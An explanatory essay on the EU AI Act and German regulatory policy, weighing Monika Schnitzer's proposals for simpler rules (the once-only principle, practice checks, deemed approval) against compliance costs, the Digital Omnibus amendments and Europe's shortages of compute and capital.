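EFI criticized parts of the Act as extremely laborious to implement, citing the transparency duties, double regulation and poor coordination with other digital laws. It also expected small firms and startups to have too little influence on the technical standards, which were late. It warned that lasting uncertainty slows innovation and leads to bad decisions. The majority of the Council, including Schnitzer, had made a similar point about ambiguous requirements.

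EFI was writing before the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, which has since removed the uncertainty about dates, though not about enforcement.

### How rules can encourage adoption

Rules can also make firms more willing to use AI. Suppose the engineering company faces the 2% risk and would lose €10,000 by buying the system. A new law raises its compliance cost by €5,000 but halves the risk to 1%, because the supplier has to test the system and the company knows what it must do to avoid a claim. The company would now gain €5,000 by buying the system, so it does. A law can only have this effect if firms understand it and the tests prevent actual harm.

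Even critics of the Act accept part of this argument. The economics ministry's advisory board called legal certainty the Act's most important contribution to innovation, so it urged the government to press for guidelines quickly. SAP, Germany's largest software company, told Hacker and colleagues that it would rather comply with one European law than with 27 national ones. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance said clear definitions give consumers the trust a market needs. Wambach was more cautious, because people had also hoped the GDPR would bring uniform rules and been disappointed.

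Civil society groups think the complaints are premature. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a digital rights organisation, said that nobody yet knows how the Act will work in practice, and asked whom the supposedly endangered innovation would serve. He is right that it is too early to know, but this also applies to the Act's benefits, since statements about trust are as much opinions as the complaints about costs.

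### What else holds Europe back

In the Franco-German statement that Schnitzer co-signed, Aghion and colleagues listed eight areas for reform, and compliance burdens were only part of one of them. Their main concern about AI was a shortage of computing power. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and China had 15%, while France and Germany had very little. The EU hoped to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for four large computing centres, while Microsoft alone planned to spend about $120 billion in two years. EFI adds that a new data centre in Germany can wait up to seven years for a connection to the power grid. The shortage of computing power matters most to companies that develop large models, because a firm that only wants to use AI can usually rent it from abroad.

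Capital is the second problem. European households save about €1.4 trillion a year, according to Aghion and colleagues, but some €300 billion of European savings goes abroad annually, much of it to the United States. They blame a shortage of venture capital, a lack of large pension funds that invest in young firms, and insolvency laws that differ between countries. According to EFI, EU investors put $13.1 billion of venture capital into AI in 2025, compared with $119.8 billion from American investors. Some companies in the Bertelsmann study said that the AI Act makes investors more sceptical. The Act may add slightly to the problem, but Europe was short of venture capital long before it.

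The third problem is that European markets are still divided. Aghion and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that trade costs within Europe in 2020 were equivalent to a tariff of 44% on manufactured goods and 110% on services. Divided markets also make fixed costs harder to bear. A startup that spends €200,000 on compliance uses up 10% of its turnover if it sells €2 million of software in Germany, but only 2% if it can sell €10 million across the EU. A single AI law should help if national authorities apply it in the same way.

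The Council also gives an explanation that has little to do with regulation. *Strukturwandel in Deutschland* (2025), its chapter on structural change, notes that American productivity has grown faster than German productivity since the mid-1990s, decades before the AI Act. One likely reason is that European firms use digital technology less, and less effectively, partly because they lack resources and management skills.

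The Sachverständigenrat also expects the shift towards services with stagnant productivity to lower Germany's productivity growth by about 0.15 percentage points a year. Better use of AI, above all in business services, could counteract this. But if managers don't know how to reorganise work around AI, their firms will gain little from it and won't buy it just because the rules are lighter. Aghion and colleagues recommended programmes like Britain's "Catapult" centres, which help small firms adopt AI, and its "skills bootcamps", which retrain workers.

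## Schnitzer's proposals for simpler rules

Schnitzer generally wants to keep rules and make them easier to follow. Most of her proposals concern German administration, so some fit the AI Act better than others. For example, the Act already lets firms test products under supervision, but it contains few approval procedures to which deemed approval could apply.

### Steering without micromanagement

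Schnitzer's model for a simple rule is the carbon price. Suppose one factory can avoid a tonne of CO₂ for €30 and another for €100. If the state orders each to cut one tonne, the two cuts cost €130. If it charges €60 a tonne instead, the first factory cuts and the second pays the charge. If the first factory can cut two tonnes at €30 each, the same total reduction costs €60 instead of €130. The state doesn't have to know either factory's costs or tell anyone which machines to buy.

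Schnitzer offered no equivalent for AI. Liability may come closest, because a firm that has to pay for the harm its system causes has a reason to prevent it and can work out how. But she wants to limit liability, which would weaken that incentive. Rejected job applicants may also never find out that software treated them unfairly, and so may never sue.

Lawmakers could also regulate results. For example, they could limit how much more often hiring software may reject qualified women than qualified men, and leave the method to the provider. The Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz, an expert panel appointed by the German economics ministry, leaned this way in *KI, Wettbewerb & Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (2026). In a recommendation on data, it said regulation should focus more on what a system produces and less on the data that go into it. This sounds simpler than the Act's long list of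 duties, but someone would still have to decide which applicants were qualified, and employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done.

Corinne Flick, who interviewed Schnitzer for Focus, asked about the "chainsaw", which Argentina's president Javier Milei made a symbol of mass deregulation. Schnitzer said she saw no merit in it. As she understands it, the state would first abolish everything and then bring back what it turned out to need. She said this was causing massive disruption in the United States, for example in health and consumer protection, where people have to be able to trust that the products they buy are safe.

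That argument applies quite well to AI, since applicants can't inspect the software that ranks them any more than patients can test a pill. But it only supports having some rules for such software, and leaves open whether the Act's particular duties are the right ones.

### Giving data once

Flick asked which three measures Schnitzer would introduce immediately, and she began with the once-only principle. A firm would enter its data once, and authorities would share it with each other on request. This requires Germany to finish linking its public databases, a project known as register modernisation. Schnitzer expected savings in the billions and said worries about data protection were holding the project up.

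The Sachverständigenrat also expects broad relief from the once-only principle, provided register modernisation speeds up considerably. Germany's four bureaucracy relief acts since 2015 were much narrower. Together they saved firms about €2.7 billion, which the Council called symbolic compared with total costs.

The once-only principle would do little for the startup that sells hiring software. The startup mostly keeps its documentation on file and shows it to an authority on request, so it has few submissions to combine. Its main expense is producing the evidence, such as accuracy test results, which it has to do at least once anyway.

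The principle would help more where several laws require similar work. A bank that uses AI to judge creditworthiness may have to assess the risks to personal data under the GDPR and the risks to fundamental rights under the AI Act. The panel's academic commentary criticizes these assessments for differing in scope, procedure and responsible authority. The Act does let the bank build on its GDPR assessment when it writes the second one.

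Cybersecurity is another example. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that high-risk systems that meet certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also count as meeting the AI Act's security requirements. A single proof of compliance then covers both laws, which is close to what Schnitzer wants.

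### Checking rules in practice

Her second measure, the practice check, would test how a new rule works before it takes effect. She also wants drafters to write laws that people can quickly understand and apply.

In 2022, the economics ministry developed a version of this check, which the Sachverständigenrat lists among the tools for improving existing rules. Officials review an entire process with the firms and authorities involved. For solar panels, they followed every step from the decision to build to the first kilowatt-hour and found more than 50 obstacles. A law that addressed some of them reduced one-off bureaucracy costs by €27.1 million and regular costs by €0.4 million. These savings are small, but they don't include the value of building panels sooner.

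The EU has already adopted the AI Act, but there is still time to do this before the high-risk duties start in December 2027. The Bundesnetzagentur could follow a startup that makes hiring software from its first prototype to its first sale, and note where the instructions are unclear or two authorities require the same thing. Germany could then fix its own forms and guidance, but it would have to persuade the EU to change the duties.

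A practice check can also improve an unnecessary procedure. The Council praised a similar "digital check" of electricity tax relief, for which officials expected applications to rise from 30,000 to 660,000 a year. An online procedure allowed many of them to be processed automatically, and the law saved firms €15.4 million a year. Grimm objected that the governing parties planned to cut the tax for everyone, after which nobody would have to apply. It would likewise be worth checking whether anyone uses the AI Act's EU database before making it easier to register a system there.

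A check also can't account for technology that doesn't exist yet. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. For such cases, the Council discussed sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless parliament renews it. Germany's regulatory control council, an independent body that reviews the costs of new laws, had suggested them for fields where technology changes quickly, but warned that time limits on all rules would create legal uncertainty. A fixed review date is probably better than an expiry date for the AI Act, because startups would hesitate to spend money on complying with a law that might disappear.

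The Council also suggested an "innovation check", in which ministries would consult outside experts, identify how a bill might hinder innovation and attach the findings to the bill. Grimm, who rejected most of the chapter's approach, supported the check.

### When silence counts as approval

Schnitzer's third measure was deemed approval, under which an application counts as approved if the authority has not decided by a reasonable deadline. She would use it wherever it is justifiable, and gave the example of a building permit that takes too long. The Council was more cautious. Germany already uses deemed approval for mobile phone masts and some housing, and the Council wanted to evaluate the results before extending it to similar procedures. Grimm warned that overloaded authorities might let through applications that nobody had looked at.

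Providers of hiring software check compliance themselves, so there is no official approval to speed up. The text from Osborne Clarke does require an outside check for some biometric systems and regulated products, but deemed approval is poorly suited to these cases. Suppose a delay costs a lift manufacturer €20,000, and there is a 1% chance that the unfinished check would have caught a fault that later causes €5 million of harm. The expected harm is €50,000, so it is better to wait. For a garage, the same chance of a fault might involve only €100,000 of damage. The expected harm is then €1,000, and waiting makes much less sense.

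The Act as adopted in 2024 does use deemed approval for real-world tests of high-risk systems. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the test may go ahead, provided national law allows tacit approval. Deemed approval is easier to justify here because such tests are temporary, participants generally have to consent, and the provider must be able to reverse the system's decisions.

### Uniform rules across Germany

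Schnitzer also wants the same rules and IT standards in every German state. She told Focus that each state has its own data protection commissioner, and that Germany should simplify its federal system so that authorities don't get in each other's way. She thinks such a reform has to come from the very top. The Sachverständigenrat made a narrower proposal, which was to use common software for municipal tasks that leave no room for local discretion, such as issuing identity cards.

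The Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz went further than either and recommended a single data protection authority for the whole country, which could noticeably help AI firms. A single authority would at least give the same answer to every firm that tests its software for bias, though a mistaken or overly strict answer would then apply everywhere. Germany would have to change its law to create such an authority.

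### The proposals she co-signed

Aghion and colleagues called for flexible rules that would let firms test ideas in real conditions. The AI Act meets this proposal more directly than any other Schnitzer has put her name to. Under the amended Act, every member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, and the AI Office may set up another for the whole EU, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline back from August 2026, so it delayed a form of relief as well as the burdens.

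German towns have already tried out AI in this way. In Lemgo, researchers let AI control traffic lights, first in a laboratory and then on real streets, and travel times fell by 10%. Experiments with hiring software are harder to judge, because an unfair rejection may only become visible after many applications. A sandbox also helps only the firms that get a place.

The economists' proposal to abolish rules that cost more than they achieve is much harder to apply. Suppose 500 providers of hiring software each spend €200,000 a year on complying with the Act, or €100 million in total. If this prevents 10,000 unfair rejections, the rules are worth having as long as preventing each one is worth at least €10,000. If it prevents only 2,000, preventing each one must be worth at least €50,000. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Economists could estimate the lost wages, but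 it's much less clear what price to put on discrimination.

According to the academic commentary for the Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz, nobody can weigh costs and benefits exactly, so calls for deregulation always rest partly on values. Weighing them can still be useful for individual duties. For example, if a form costs firms €5 million a year and no authority reads it, we can conclude that it should be abolished without putting a monetary value on discrimination.

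The 28th regime would need new EU law. Companies that work across borders could choose a common European corporate charter and insolvency regime, so a startup would not have to learn a new system in each country. In August 2025 the European Commission was still consulting on the idea and planned a proposal for early 2026. Aghion and colleagues feared that national interests might block it, and suggested that France and Germany start with a common framework for their own fast-growing startups. These changes would not remove any duties under the AI Act, but they could make it easier for companies to sell in more countries and spread the cost of compliance over more customers.

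The economists' plan to spread AI to smaller firms depends more on money and training than on new law. The Act originally required firms to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The Digital Omnibus softened this into a duty to take steps to promote that understanding, and called on governments to help with courses and information. A free course would probably help a small firm more than the softer wording.

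Besides regulatory relief, the economists wanted a Franco-German AI Security Institute to help protect computing centres from cyberattacks and prevent hostile states from stealing advanced models. They wanted to start with the most urgent problems and prepare for a European institute later. The AI Act already requires providers of the most powerful models to secure them, and the institute could supply expertise that individual companies lack. But the economists did not propose it to protect job applicants or patients from AI systems, so it could not replace the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

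### The competition commission's programme

The competition panel named the AI Act directly, which Schnitzer has not done. Its 15 members included managers from SAP, Siemens and Deutsche Telekom, the head of the German startup association and several professors. They presented their final report to the ministers for economic affairs and digital affairs on 28 April 2026 (Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, 2026).

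The Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz distinguished between rules that keep markets open, such as competition law, and rules with other aims that sometimes cause disproportionate work. It wanted the government to enforce the first group strictly and simplify the second, in which it placed the AI Act and the GDPR. It agreed with Schnitzer and her co-signatories on sandboxes, and with the Council on sunset clauses for some rules. It also wanted a moratorium on new EU digital laws until the EU has simplified the existing ones. Schnitzer has complained about how rules pile up, but she didn't ask for a moratorium.

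The panel's most far-reaching idea for the Act was to treat products for businesses differently from products for consumers. Cedrik Neike, a Siemens board member who sat on the panel, argued that industrial and household robots carry very different risks, and that existing machinery law already covers much of the industrial side. His argument is reasonable for AI that analyses data from machines, though Siemens would also benefit from the change. But a general exemption for business products would also remove protection for people who didn't buy the product but could be harmed by it, such as job applicants assessed by hiring software.

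The panel also opposed additional regulation without evidence of market failure. An economist could well find one in hiring software. If an employer saves money by using carelessly built software while rejected applicants bear much of the harm, the employer has too little financial reason to choose better software.

### Which of her aims the Digital Omnibus meets

The European Union's *Verordnung (EU) 2026/1744 des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2026) states in its recitals that it aims to make compliance easier without lowering protection. This aim is close to Schnitzer's principle and far from sweeping deregulation.

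Several changes fit her aims well. AI in machinery now has to meet only the safety rules for that sector, which must offer equivalent protection. Registering a system in the EU database requires less information. The new definition of a "safety component" is narrower and should no longer cover AI that only shortens waiting times for a lift, though it should still cover AI that prevents the doors from closing on someone.

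Companies with fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover can now use simplified documentation and a quality-management system suited to their size, according to *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know as the AI Omnibus Enters* (2026) by ACT, a trade association that lobbied for this change. A startup therefore no longer loses these reliefs when it hires its 250th employee. Wider rules on real-world testing and sandbox access have applied since August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* (2026).

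The longest delay, 16 months for listed uses such as hiring, gives firms time to prepare but leaves the eventual work much the same, so it is not a simplification in Schnitzer's sense. It also makes job applicants wait longer for protection. The Omnibus does nothing to link German registers or merge the state data protection authorities.

It even adds a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. A new rule can be a sensible response to a new harm, though this one may look like Schnitzer's "democratic reaction trap". Lawmakers mostly avoided micromanagement by requiring providers to take reasonable and effective precautions and listing technical methods such as filtering only as examples.
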